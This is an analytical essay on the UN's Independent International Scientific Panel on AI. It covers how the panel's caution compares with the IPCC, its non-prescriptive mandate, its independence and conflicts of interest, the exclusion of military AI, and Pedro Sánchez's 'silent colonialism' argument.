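Climate researchers have studied the effect that Ressa described. They argue that a claim has to satisfy the most sceptical author before everyone will sign it, and that leaving it out is often quicker than persuading that author. Scientists may also fear a false alarm more than a missed danger, since a false alarm can damage their reputation immediately.

The best-known example is sea level. In 2001, the IPCC projected a rise of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. Its 2007 report gave 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The top figure dropped partly because the report left out a possible speeding-up of ice flow in Greenland and Antarctica, which its models could not yet represent. The report stated this and added that larger rises were possible, but the lower number was easier to quote than the caveat. In 2013, with better estimates of ice flow, the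 IPCC raised the top of its likely range to 82 centimetres.

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill, Webster and colleagues, 2007) used this case to argue that the search for agreement had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. It argued that assessments should give policymakers a fuller account of expert disagreement. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2013) found that IPCC assessments had underestimated several effects of warming. It called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and traced it to scientists' professional habits of restraint. If this explanation is right, a different voting rule would remove only part of the problem.

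Other evidence goes against a general rule. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, including some from the IPCC, with what later happened. Fourteen were consistent with the observations once the researchers allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. The IPCC has also erred by overstating a risk. A chapter of its 2007 assessment stated, with no sound basis, that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010.

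Caution seems to be more dangerous when scientists know that something could happen but cannot yet model it, as with the ice sheets in 2007. Much of the AI panel's subject is like this, including the loss of control over AI agents. Climate researchers could compare old projections with measured temperatures and sea levels, but the panel made few predictions that anyone could check this way. For example, it wrote that if the current trend continues, AI agents will "soon" complete software tasks that take people days or weeks, but it gave no date.

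### When agreement comes from shared assumptions

The opposite worry is that the members agreed too easily. Ressa found it striking that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place", and she took this as a sign that the findings were sound. Their agreement could also mean that they had similar training and had read the same papers.

A result in probability that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows why this matters. Suppose 39 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If they all copy their answer from the same source, the vote will be unanimous but right only 60 per cent of the time. Real experts fall somewhere in between, and an outsider can infer less from their agreement when they depend on the same evidence.

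The members come from many countries, but most are professors. They warned in their report that research on AI's effects comes mainly from rich, English-speaking countries, and that economic studies tend to cover large firms and formal jobs. A member from Uganda or Chile may notice what this research leaves out, but often has no local study to cite in response.

The panel also relied on the International AI Safety Report for its synthesis of AI's risks. Governments should not count agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation, especially since Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. The panel's members did argue about how much weight to give risks and opportunities, which suggests that they did not all start from the same view. Outside reviewers who rejected some of the panel's assumptions would provide a better test, but the panel had not consulted any when it published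 its first report.

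## Scientific assessment without policy recommendations

In Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asks the panel for "one annual policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report". Any thematic briefs count as part of that report, so they must be non-prescriptive too. The resolution does not define "policy-relevant" or "non-prescriptive". In ordinary use, a policy-relevant report deals with something governments have to decide, and a non-prescriptive one does not tell them what to decide. The resolution leaves discussion of policy to the Global Dialogue.

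The wording closely follows a formula from climate science. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports on environmental talks, describes IPCC reports as "policy relevant but not policy prescriptive". Diplomats seem to have agreed early on the wording for the AI panel. It is the same in the UN General Assembly's June 2025 draft and in the final text, although they rewrote much else in between.

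The United Nations says on its website that the reports should "inform rather than dictate" policy choices. On the same page, it calls the panel an "early-warning system", but it is hard to warn people without implying that they should respond.

### Four ways to use one experiment

In its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with an AI tutor that gave them hints, and some without AI. During practice, the chatbot group did 48 per cent better than the students without AI, and the tutor group did 127 per cent better. In a later assessment, the chatbot group underperformed.

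A scientific panel could turn this into four kinds of statement. Apart from the first, the examples are made up:

- A finding reports what researchers observed: "Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot underperformed in a later assessment."
- A conditional statement connects a goal with a way to reach it: "If schools want students to retain what they learn, evidence suggests that an AI tutor should give hints."
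- A warning describes a harm that could follow: "Students who rely on ordinary chatbots could leave school knowing less mathematics than their homework suggests."
- A recommendation tells somebody what to do: "Education ministries should keep ordinary chatbots out of mathematics lessons."

The experiment alone cannot justify the recommendation. A ministry would also have to consider what the alternatives cost, whether the result holds outside Türkiye, and how much it wants students to learn to use chatbots. The conditional statement leaves these judgments to the ministry.

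This difference is smaller when nobody could reject the goal. The members wrote, for example, that realising AI's full benefits while minimising its risks "requires good governance". The statement is conditional in form, but no government would say it doesn't want the benefits, and the disagreement is over what "good" governance means.

### What governments asked for on 19 June

When the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly, several governments asked for recommendations, which the resolution rules out. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", especially for developing countries, according to UN Transcripts. China wanted practical recommendations that would give countries a "scientific pathway" for developing AI. The Philippines asked for specific, science-based recommendations for developing countries.

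India aligned itself with the Group of 77's statement but departed from it by asking that the panel keep strictly to its mandate and avoid "policy prescription". Switzerland likewise said that drafting political recommendations was not the panel's role.

The European Union and the United Kingdom accepted the rule against policy recommendations. They asked how the panel's members would tell governments if the findings clearly pointed to a need for action, without overstepping their mandate. France urged the panel not to be afraid to sound the alarm, but didn't mention the mandate.

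About halfway through the meeting, Bengio answered that the panel does not make recommendations. China and the Philippines still asked for them afterward, perhaps because they were reading prepared statements.

His reason was that recommendations would quickly politicise the panel and make it harder for members to stick to the evidence. The Group of 77 had asked about financing, technology transfer and barriers caused by intellectual property, issues on which rich and poor countries often have opposing interests. If the panel recommended weaker patent protection for AI, for example, one side would quote it in negotiations and the other would have a reason to attack the science or try to get different experts appointed in 2029.

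Bengio expanded on this at the report's launch on 1 July, saying that truth gets distorted when people mix it with preferences, according to UN Transcripts' record of the press conference. He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. This only partly supports his case, because the IPCC also avoids prescribing policy. The wrangling happens because governments approve the summaries, so the example is a better argument for keeping governments out of the drafting, which the panel also does.

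Ressa was less careful with the word "recommend". Nine minutes after Bengio's answer in June, she told governments that policy was their job and added, "So we recommend, but you must create and implement policies". She may have misspoken, since she had just described the panel's work as providing definitions and scientific evidence. But she had also told the Assembly that the window to act was open and that the panel was asking governments to act. She urged them to act without saying how, which is closer to a warning than a recommendation.

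### Testing the preliminary report

Most of the report consists of findings, but some sentences are harder to classify.

The members wrote that "agentic AI is a step change that demands action" and that liability rules need to take account of who controlled an AI agent when it caused harm. These statements barely stay within the panel's mandate. The members warn governments that their present rules don't suit AI agents, but leave them to decide whether the developer, the business using the agent or somebody else should pay. A government that prefers to wait could still object that the panel has rejected its policy, because "demands action" rules out doing nothing.

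The members went further in a passage on manipulative chatbots, where they wrote that "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". They had just argued against banning all access to generative AI for minors, saying that a ban would conflict with useful applications in education and healthcare and would not protect adults. They thus favoured one policy and rejected another, which falls outside the mandate. A defender could read the sentence on legal incentives as a conditional statement about how to make chatbots safer, but it would then need evidence that such incentives work better than, say, voluntary standards. The passage cites none, and the members admit near the end of the report that evidence on whether governance instruments work "remains thin".

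The clearest breach is in the chapter on human rights: "The most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture." This recommends that governments regulate how companies design persuasive systems and worry less about individual posts. The members had evidence that design matters. One study they cite found that additional training after a model's initial training could make it up to 51 per cent more persuasive. But whether this change is the most urgent depends on how much a government values free expression, public order and its other priorities, which no experiment can settle. The members could have written that if governments want to reduce manipulation, rules on design are likely to address more of its causes. They took this approach elsewhere, writing that shared international standards "could mitigate risks".

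The resolution gives no procedure for deciding whether a sentence is prescriptive, and nobody has the job of settling disputes about it. A government that thinks the members have written something prescriptive can complain at one of the Assembly's briefings or seek to change the mandate in the 2027 review.

### What the speakers said at the launch

"My message to governments is simple: do not wait," Guterres said at the launch (UN News, 2026). This was a recommendation, but he is not a member of the panel and its mandate does not bind him. He left before the co-chairs spoke, out of respect for the panel's independence, but journalists still received the findings together with his advice.

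The co-chairs had to defend the rule against policy recommendations repeatedly. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new AI models before their release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role. Yet he had said in his opening remarks that the problems had to be tackled internationally, because cyberattacks and other misuse cross borders. The United States, which opposes multilateral governance of AI, could fairly call that a policy position, though most governments would see it as common sense.

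Ressa described the report as policy-relevant but not prescriptive "by design", which she said made it usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. She later summarised the passage on system architecture as advice to regulate "the persuasion and manipulation machinery itself", which is a recommendation. She called it the strongest "directional claim" in the report.

Whether the rule covers spoken remarks is debatable. The resolution applies "non-prescriptive" to the summary report and doesn't mention interviews or press conferences. Bengio pointed out that he, Ressa and many of their colleagues take part in policy debates outside the panel. Ressa once told reporters that she was speaking "not as a panel chair" when she suggested that they take the matter to the public if governments failed to act. Without such a signal, listeners can't easily tell whether they are hearing the panel's view or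 a member's own.

### Is a bare statement of findings neutral?

The best argument against a strict reading of the rule is that evidence about AI lags behind the technology. Bengio explained in June that researchers need months or years to study an effect of AI and publish their results, while companies release the technology without waiting. He said at the launch that studies of AI and jobs typically take one or two years, and the systems improve in the meantime.

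Suppose a government has to decide this year whether to restrict a new kind of AI agent, but solid evidence about its effects will not arrive for two years. A panel that reports only established findings will have little to say about the agent. Officials may take that silence to mean the agent is safe, and if they do nothing, companies will go on selling it. The panel's caution will then have helped those who wanted no restriction, even though it recommended nothing. By the time the evidence arrives, any harm may be difficult to undo.

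This does not show that the panel should recommend restrictions, because acting early can also do harm, for example by delaying a useful medical tool over a danger that never appears. A panel that always advised caution would be as partial as one whose silence always favoured delay. South Korea's representative wanted governance to be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven", without waiting for harm to happen.

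Bengio replied with an argument from risk management. Governments may guard against a risk that never materialises, or they may ignore one because the evidence is weak and then suffer the harm. To choose sensibly, they need to know how bad each outcome would be. Bengio said the panel can give them that information, and they can then decide how much risk to accept.

A government can have good reason to act on weak evidence when the possible damage is very large, and to wait for better evidence when it is small. Suppose a safety measure costs €10 million and would completely prevent a certain accident. If the accident would cause €1 billion in damage, the measure pays for itself on average when the chance of an accident is above 1 per cent. If the damage would be only €20 million, the chance has to be above 50 per cent.

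This is a convincing answer to the charge that the panel must either recommend policies or stay silent. The panel can describe what might happen, how likely that is and how much harm it would do, and still leave the decision to governments. The preliminary report only partly does this. The members gave economic forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold. They also warned of catastrophic outcomes from the loss of control over AI systems, but did not estimate their likelihood or scale, so a government could not use that warning for even the simple calculation above.

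Estimating the stakes also involves some judgement about values, such as whether to count lost jobs and damaged trust or only deaths and financial losses. The panel could deal with this by listing each kind of harm separately and letting each government weigh them.

### Where civilian AI ends

The mandate's other limit, the exclusion of military AI, is in the resolution's preamble rather than in the numbered paragraphs that set out the panel's tasks. An earlier draft mentioned the "non-military domain" only to describe the commitments in the Global Digital Compact. The Assembly deals with military AI separately. It adopted its first resolution on the subject in December 2024, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*.

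At the June briefing, Russia insisted that the report should cover only non-military AI. Bengio agreed that military applications were outside the panel's scope, but said that the same AI capabilities could help criminals and terrorists, whom the panel does cover. On chemical and biological weapons, the members likewise discussed misuse by non-state groups and left out anything that concerned the military.

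Excluding military uses divides the subject by who uses a system and for what purpose, which works for an autonomous weapon but less well for software. The report describes how an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely by sending it two malformed packets of data. A maintainer could use the discovery to repair the system, a criminal to extort money from a company, and an army to disable an enemy's computers. The technical finding is the same in all three cases, and the panel can publish it if it doesn't discuss the military use.

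A government that wants to protect its hospitals or power grid may not know who is attacking them. The panel can tell the government what AI systems can do and how criminals use them, but it cannot assess how armed forces use the same systems, even though some of the most capable attackers may work for states.

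## What independence means for the panel

Resolution 79/325 lists independence among the panel's guiding principles but does not define it. In June 2026, Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel was independent of any company, government or institution, "even the UN itself". Members could face pressure from governments, AI companies, the UN offices that support them, their own employers and their earlier public positions. A rule against one kind of pressure may do little about another. Members must not take instructions from anyone, for example, but this does not stop a company from promoting a researcher who avoids awkward findings.

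### The safeguards and which rules are public

After the June briefing, the European Union's representative asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, since many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. The EU also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the panel's internal discussions.

Ressa replied that interest in the panel differed from interference, according to UN Transcripts. She thought it was healthy that governments, companies and civil society were all watching the panel closely. She listed safeguards against interference: continuing disclosure of conflicts of interest, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, strict limits on who could see documents or attend meetings, and service in a personal capacity. Members also raised any worries about undue influence with one another.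 She did not say who reviews the disclosures or what happens when one reveals a conflict, such as whether the member must leave the discussion or only tell colleagues.

Only some of these rules are public:

| Safeguard | Public rule | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Service in a personal capacity | Resolution 79/325 | Private pressure on members |
| No instructions from governments or others | UN regulations of 2002 for experts on mission | Private pressure on members |
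| Continuing disclosure of conflicts | Resolution 79/325 | The disclosures and who reviews them |
| Confidentiality | Apparently none | The terms and whom they bind |
| Limits on access to meetings and drafts | Apparently none | Who had access |
| Limited roles for support staff | Short descriptions by the UN and the panel | Which passages staff drafted |
| Publication of donations | Resolution 79/325 | Amounts and conditions |

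"Expert on mission" is a legal status for people who work for the UN without joining its staff. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

The disclosures cover financial, professional and personal interests, but the UN General Assembly did not ask anyone to publish them. It is unclear whether governments saw them before voting on the members in February 2026. Ukraine objected to the expert nominated by Russia over a possible conflict of interest, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The UN does not appear to have explained publicly how it assessed the case.

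Confidentiality can protect independence. If Meta cannot read the drafts, a panel member who works there can more easily support a sentence that Meta would dislike. Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether the member did so. But the panel could publish its confidentiality and access rules without opening its meetings.

### Governments

Governments nominate candidates, approve the list of members and give money. They can also change the panel's terms in 2027 and will appoint new members in 2029. Some current members have official roles at home. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission, according to the United Nations. Qinghua Lu works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. A government that disliked a finding could end an appointment or a grant without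 giving an instruction.

The main safeguard of the panel's independence is that neither governments nor the UN approve its text. Governments did not negotiate the preliminary report in public, the way they negotiate IPCC summaries, but outsiders cannot tell whether any government spoke to a member in private.

Money is a more practical concern. Three governments, those of Germany, Japan and Spain, are among the panel's donors, and four of the 40 members come from those countries. This is weak evidence of influence, because all three countries have strong AI research and would probably have had members anyway. The size of each donation matters more. If four donors gave equal shares, the panel could lose one and continue with three-quarters of the money, but if one donor gave 90 per cent, its withdrawal could end the in-person meetings. Outsiders cannot tell how much the panel depends on any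 one donor without knowing the amounts.

### AI companies

The rules barely limit how many members may come from industry. The cap of two members per affiliation would in principle allow all 40 members to be company employees, two from each of 20 firms. In 2025, when the European Commission recruited 60 experts for the EU's own scientific panel on AI, it required them to be independent of any AI provider. The UN panel's members at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce would probably not have qualified.

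A good argument for including company researchers is that companies do much of the most advanced AI research, and a panel without anyone who has worked on it recently could misjudge what the systems can do. But if they join, readers need to know how the panel handles subjects in which those researchers' employers have a stake.

The preliminary report mentions panel members' employers in several places. A box on open-source AI, meaning models that others can download and adapt, names Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat. Each of these companies employs a panel member. The bibliography lists a trade-press article on the accuracy of a health assistant that runs on GigaChat. The governance chapter mentions AI Journey, a conference that Sberbank organises, as a place where developers, governments and scientists already talk.

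None of this is improper in itself. Most surveys of open models would include Llama and Gemma, and a global panel has reason to mention Russian models. The box also warns that developers cannot withdraw a model after releasing it openly. But the panel has not said who drafted these passages or whether members stay out of discussions about their employers' products.

Other parts of the report are unwelcome to large AI companies. The members wrote that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". If company employees tried to keep criticism of the industry out of the report, they failed here.

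### Members' employers and earlier commitments

Membership is unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, so members live on salaries from elsewhere and need employers who will tolerate two or three panel meetings a week. CEPIS's *European Commission Seeks Experts for New AI Scientific Panel* reports that the EU pays the experts on its panel. Paying the UN panel's members would not remove their loyalty to their employers, but it would make the work easier for people whose employers gain nothing from it.

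An employer can also influence research by deciding what its staff may publish. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that some technology companies with employees on the panel have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research. The article links to coverage of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. A Google researcher serving on the panel in a personal capacity does not speak for the company, but may still have to consider its views.

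Academics have commitments too. Bengio has warned for years about losing control of advanced AI, and co-leads LawZero, which works on safer systems. Ressa has long campaigned against manipulation on social media and told the General Assembly that she was speaking partly as a victim of it. The report covers both subjects at length. Its bibliography includes work by Bengio and at least three other members: Bernhard Schölkopf, Sonia Livingstone and Bilal Mateen.

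Leading researchers who write an assessment normally cite some of their own work, because it is part of the evidence they have to cover. A declaration of shareholdings would not reveal their intellectual commitments, but readers can usually look these up. The usual remedy is to have people with different views work on the same chapter. The panel has not published who is in its working groups, so outsiders cannot check whether it did this.

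### The UN, and Oweke's account of the secretariat dispute

Oweke published his article on 10 June 2026, nine days before the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly. He had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations.

In his view, governments will ignore a scientific body like the panel if its findings have no connection to their priorities, but nobody will trust the science if governments interfere too much. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a greater role in nominating experts. Countries of the Global North strongly opposed any such channel. Protecting the panel from large technology companies was much less controversial.

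Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN itself. Oweke described UN bodies competing for shrinking donations, fighting over mandates and lobbying governments to strengthen their position. Governments therefore wanted the UN to give the panel only administrative and logistical help. He wrote that they were unwilling to entrust this to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) and turned to the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together many UN bodies.

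The drafting history fits his account. Negotiators added the working group between the second revised draft and the third, which is the UN General Assembly text of June 2025. The final resolution asks the Secretary-General to draw on capacities from across the UN, "including" those of the working group.

In practice, ODET took the lead. It ran a consultation on the panel's design, to which AI Policy Lab (2025), a research group at Umeå University in Sweden, responded. ODET then reviewed the candidates with ITU and UNESCO. At the vote in February, the American representative objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, Inquirer Plus reported. ODET now coordinates the secretariat. The preliminary report lists nine people under coordination, fundraising and communications, all of them from ODET, and lists ITU and UNESCO staff only among the rapporteurs.

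This does not breach the resolution, which leaves the arrangements to the Secretary-General, but it differs from what Oweke says governments intended. The United Nations also describes the secretariat's role more broadly than he did, saying it may give "other substantive support" if the panel asks. According to a footnote in the report, the three people who helped with drafting had to share what they produced as part of the secretariat. ODET may therefore have seen drafts, although Ressa had spoken of strict limits on access.

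The members wrote in the report that developers, governments and scientists needed a more permanent forum for discussion, and that a UN-based platform was "one promising option". A scientist could reach this conclusion independently, because few other organisations include nearly every country. A UN office that hoped for a larger role in AI would also welcome it. There is no evidence that ODET suggested the sentence, but the panel could defend it more easily if outsiders could see who drafted and reviewed it.

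### No rules of procedure

Oweke's other main concern was that the resolution does not explain how the panel should adopt its rules. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, a plenary of member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, the preparation of reports and the responsibilities of experts, and a smaller bureau applies them. He wrote that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and "adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency". He expected the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to both write and administer the rules. The panel's published list of members identifies two co-chairs but no vice-chairs.

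This lets the panel work quickly, but members may have to judge colleagues' conflicts of interest under rules they wrote themselves. Published rules would let outsiders check whether, for example, a member who owns shares in a company that a chapter discusses should have withdrawn. Without them, the panel could make a reasonable decision and still struggle to convince anyone that it would have treated another member the same way.

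Oweke's background is a reason to read his argument carefully. The developing countries he represented had wanted a closer link between governments and the panel, and his warning about isolated scientists supports that position. He also took part in the dispute over governments' reluctance to rely on ODET, and ODET might describe it differently. But readers can easily confirm in the resolution that the rules are missing.

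Ressa responded to Oweke, who was in the audience, at the June briefing. She said he had named the panel's "central question", whether science could stay independent of politics and of the industry that builds AI. She said the members had felt the pull of both and had "held the line". She did not answer his points about rules of procedure or ODET. Oweke thought the panel's authority would depend on decisions made before its first annual report, so in his view it has until May 2027 to settle them.

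### The critique of the preliminary report

On 8 July 2026, the day after the first Global Dialogue ended, five researchers at AI Policy Lab criticised the panel on the website Tech Policy Press. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the panel had asked the public to trust it without providing a way to check. They did not accuse the members of serving anyone's interests.

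Their strongest evidence is that the report omits the size and conditions of the donations and any declarations of members' interests. Other scientific bodies vary in how they handle such declarations. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its authors' declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The AI panel would therefore not be unusual in keeping declarations private, but it has not yet shown that it has a similar committee to review them.

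Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel to publish individual declarations, set up such a committee and adopt rules on when members must withdraw. They also asked member states and the UN to pool donations so that no government's money supports a particular product, and to separate the panel's scientific work from ODET.

Disclosure could also help the members. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report "however competent a panel may be". If the declarations are secret, a member with nothing to hide cannot easily answer such an allegation.

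The critics' proposal to publish records of the panel's deliberations is less convincing. A member from a country with an authoritarian government, or from a large technology company, might speak less freely if the records were public. The panel could instead publish its methods and unattributed summaries of the arguments, so that readers could see how it reached its conclusions.

The article also criticised the report's evidence and priorities. Tucker and colleagues found that the panel relied heavily on evidence from AI developers or groups close to them, even though it warns that AI companies assess the safety of their own systems. This criticism is fair in general, but one of their examples is weak. The estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every few months comes from METR, a research non-profit that does not develop AI models for sale.

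They also thought the report emphasised advanced AI and catastrophic risk, in line with the research of some prominent members, and covered existing harms and inequality in less depth. The table of contents only partly supports this. Of the eight headings in the main section on evidence, two concern rapidly advancing capabilities and AI agents, while at least four concern unequal access, damage to public information or human rights. However, the "central warning" on the panel's website is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's capabilities, which supports the critics' impression. Both choices of emphasis may be reasonable, but the panel has not explained how it ranked its subjects.

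The critique overstates its case in places. It puts "no member endorses every point" in quotation marks, but the actual disclaimer says that no member is expected to. It also says it is unclear whether governments can filter the panel's reports, although the UN had ruled out reviewing or approving them. Bengio had already described the procedure for recording dissent, though not in the report itself.

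The critics had their own connections to the panel. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed it, and Tech Policy Press has received money from the Omidyar Network, while the panel has received money from the Omidyar Network Fund. Notes below the article disclose both connections, and the critics want roughly the same disclosure from panel members. The panel does not seem to have replied publicly to the article.

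### When a government is the host

The Madrid meeting is a difficult test of the panel's independence because Spain had several connections to the panel. It had co-led the negotiations over the panel's terms, which *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (The Global Observatory, 2025) calls an "arduous process". It had also given money to the UN's AI initiatives, and one of the panel's members was Spanish. Sánchez opened the meeting by accusing the AI industry, which the panel had to assess, of "silent colonialism". The members discussed the scope of their report shortly afterwards, and the concentration of AI in a few companies became one of its main subjects.

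A critic could argue that this compromised the panel even if Sánchez did not instruct the members. A speech can make one subject seem more urgent than others, and guests may not want to disappoint a host who could invite them again. Bengio later asked governments to fund more retreats, so the panel still has a reason to stay on good terms with possible hosts. Published accounts of the ceremony do not mention anyone answering Sánchez on behalf of the companies, so a company that disliked the report could argue that the members had heard only one side.

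The defence is that this is how the UN usually works. A 1985 General Assembly resolution lets UN bodies meet away from their headquarters if the host government agrees to pay the extra cost, and host governments commonly give a speech at the opening. The Assembly gave the panel no new money, so if the panel refused government invitations, it would have to rely more on foundations and companies or meet only by video. The members are also used to hearing political speeches. This one was public, so anyone can compare it with the report, which they could not do with a private conversation between a minister and a panel member.

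The published text gives some support to the defence. Sánchez blamed companies from one country, while the report names both the United States, which has 75 per cent of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China, which has 15 per cent. The subject was also not new. The UN's advisory body had raised the power of large AI companies in 2024, and Russia and Morocco complained about concentration at the June briefing. Tucker and colleagues criticised the panel for not building on the EU's AI Act, an omission that an EU government trying to promote European rules would probably not have wanted.

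These comparisons cannot rule out influence, because a host may also affect what members leave out. Drafts from before and after 22 April would be better evidence, because they would show whether concentration was already a main heading before the meeting and Sánchez's speech. If it became one only afterwards, the members would need to explain why. The agreement with Spain, if there was a written one, could show who set the agenda, who chose the speakers and whether Spanish officials attended the closed sessions. The size and conditions of Spain's contribution would show how much the panel depended on its host.

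Later meetings could provide another test of the panel's independence. The next host could be a government that defends large AI companies, with a leader who opens the meeting by praising them. If the panel still treats the concentration of AI much as it did in 2026, and no new evidence justifies a change, it would be hard to argue that its hosts decide what it finds.

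## What Sánchez meant by "silent colonialism"

Pedro Sánchez used the phrase "silent colonialism" once in his speech of 22 April 2026 and did not define it. In context, he meant that a few companies from one country were gaining lasting power over other societies by controlling the AI those societies use. He said this was happening around the world, "including Europe". He presumably called it silent because the companies need no soldiers or governors.

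Sánchez may have taken the phrase from somebody else. In the Spanish transcript, he says "efectivamente, ese colonialismo silencioso", roughly "indeed, that silent colonialism", as if agreeing with an earlier speaker. He had just mentioned the remarks by the University of Santiago de Compostela's representative. The government's unofficial English translation, *Speech by the President of the Government of Spain at the opening* (Sánchez, 2026), has "in effect" instead of the closer "indeed", which makes the possible reference harder to notice.

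### The argument step by step

Sánchez started by asking who sets the course for AI. His argument has five steps, which mix facts with judgements:

| Step | Fact or judgement |
|---|---|
| A handful of companies steer AI, while parliaments, elected governments and even the market do not | Partly factual: researchers can find out who decides what to build and release, but laws and customers also have some effect |
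| The leading companies come from one country, which has most of the world's compute (the specialised computing capacity used to train and run AI) | Factual |
| Control of this capacity is power over others | Partly factual: it depends on how easily users can go elsewhere |
| The companies use this power only for themselves | Mostly a judgement about motives |
| Public institutions must therefore set common rules for everyone | Judgement about what ought to happen |

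For the second step, Sánchez said that five companies had almost 60 per cent of the generative AI market and that their home country had 74 per cent of the world's compute. Even if these figures are right, they do not establish the third step, because five competing suppliers have much less power over a customer than one supplier has. If the five had equal shares, each would have almost 12 per cent of the market, and a customer who disliked one could go to another.

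The step is more plausible because all five companies share a nationality, so a single government could order them all to stop serving a customer abroad. That customer would be left with the other 40 per cent of the market. Sánchez did not make this point. He named the United States only when discussing investment, and he said the power lay with the companies, which he called an "oligarchy that only serves its own interests".

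His evidence for that charge was thin. He said private investors had put $286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, and asked how much had gone into safety. He was sure the amount was "minuscule", but gave no figure. Large investments show that investors expect a return, which is true of any growing industry. A company can also serve its own interests and still be useful to its customers. Sánchez only needed to make the narrower claim that the companies' interests sometimes conflict with the public's, and that there are too few checks on the companies when this happens.

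He supported the last step with examples from history, such as the steam engine, which brought child labour as well as industrial growth. He said it took scientists, trade unions, businesses and governments to turn the industrial revolution into general well-being. He added that even the creators of the most powerful models did not believe the market could govern AI alone. This is an argument for public rules, but countries could also write their own, pay for their own computers or buy from several suppliers. Sánchez wanted common rules because he thought all nations should take part as equals. He also admitted that it would be hard for regulation to achieve much without the agreement of companies, which he had just accused of caring only about themselves.

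When Sánchez made an earlier version of this argument at the launch of the Global Dialogue in September 2025, he said that neither private interests nor authoritarian regimes should keep such a powerful technology to themselves, according to the transcript from La Moncloa (2025). In Madrid he left out the authoritarian regimes and mentioned China only as a country that invested far less than the United States. The Madrid version is more pointed, but it doesn't account for the possibility that a country could replace American AI with Chinese AI and be just as dependent.

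### Colonialism in the ordinary and scholarly senses

Colonialism ordinarily means the rule of one country or people over another, usually to exploit its land, labour or resources. In its 1960 declaration on ending colonialism, the UN General Assembly condemned "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation". A colonial power makes laws, collects taxes and uses force, and the people it rules cannot vote it out. Companies have done this too, including the English East India Company, which had its own army and governed large parts of India until 1858. Sánchez could therefore accuse companies of colonialism in principle, but no AI company governs Spain or any other country in this way.

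Scholars have used the word more broadly. In *Digital Colonialism* (2019), Michael Kwet argued that the United States was reinventing colonialism in the Global South through technology, with South Africa as the main example. American companies control the software, hardware and network connections on which other countries depend. This lets them charge rent, collect data and influence politics and culture. In Kwet's account, the American state also benefits, because its intelligence agencies work with the companies on surveillance abroad.

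The popular meaning of digital colonialism is looser. DailyAI's *Colonialismo digital en la era de la inteligencia artificial* (2023) defines it as the dominance of "tech giants and powerful entities", which shape information and culture to serve their own interests. This definition does not mention a home country.

Data colonialism is a separate idea, which Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias proposed in *Data Colonialism* (2019). They compared the collection of personal data with empires' seizure of land and resources. Companies track people continuously, treat the record of their lives as raw material and profit from it. The comparison concerns the taking of a resource and applies to people in rich countries as well as poor ones. Couldry and Mejias did not claim that data collection is as violent as conquest.

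Sánchez was closer to Kwet. He spoke about market shares, compute and investment, all centred on one country, and did not mention companies taking data in that passage. But Kwet wrote about the Global South and gave the American government a large role, whereas Sánchez included Europe and blamed companies. Neo-colonialism, an older idea, may fit the word "silent" better than either of these. In 1965 Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, described it as the condition of a state that is independent in theory while its economy, and so its policy, is "directed from outside".

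### Three hard cases

Suppose a health ministry rents compute from a foreign company to run software that reads X-rays. It chose the company freely after comparing several offers, and building its own data centre would have cost more. This is ordinary trade, and the patients benefit. Five years later, the hospitals' records, staff training and other software may all depend on that supplier. If the company then doubles its price, or its home government orders it to end the service, the ministry has little choice because it can no longer leave cheaply.

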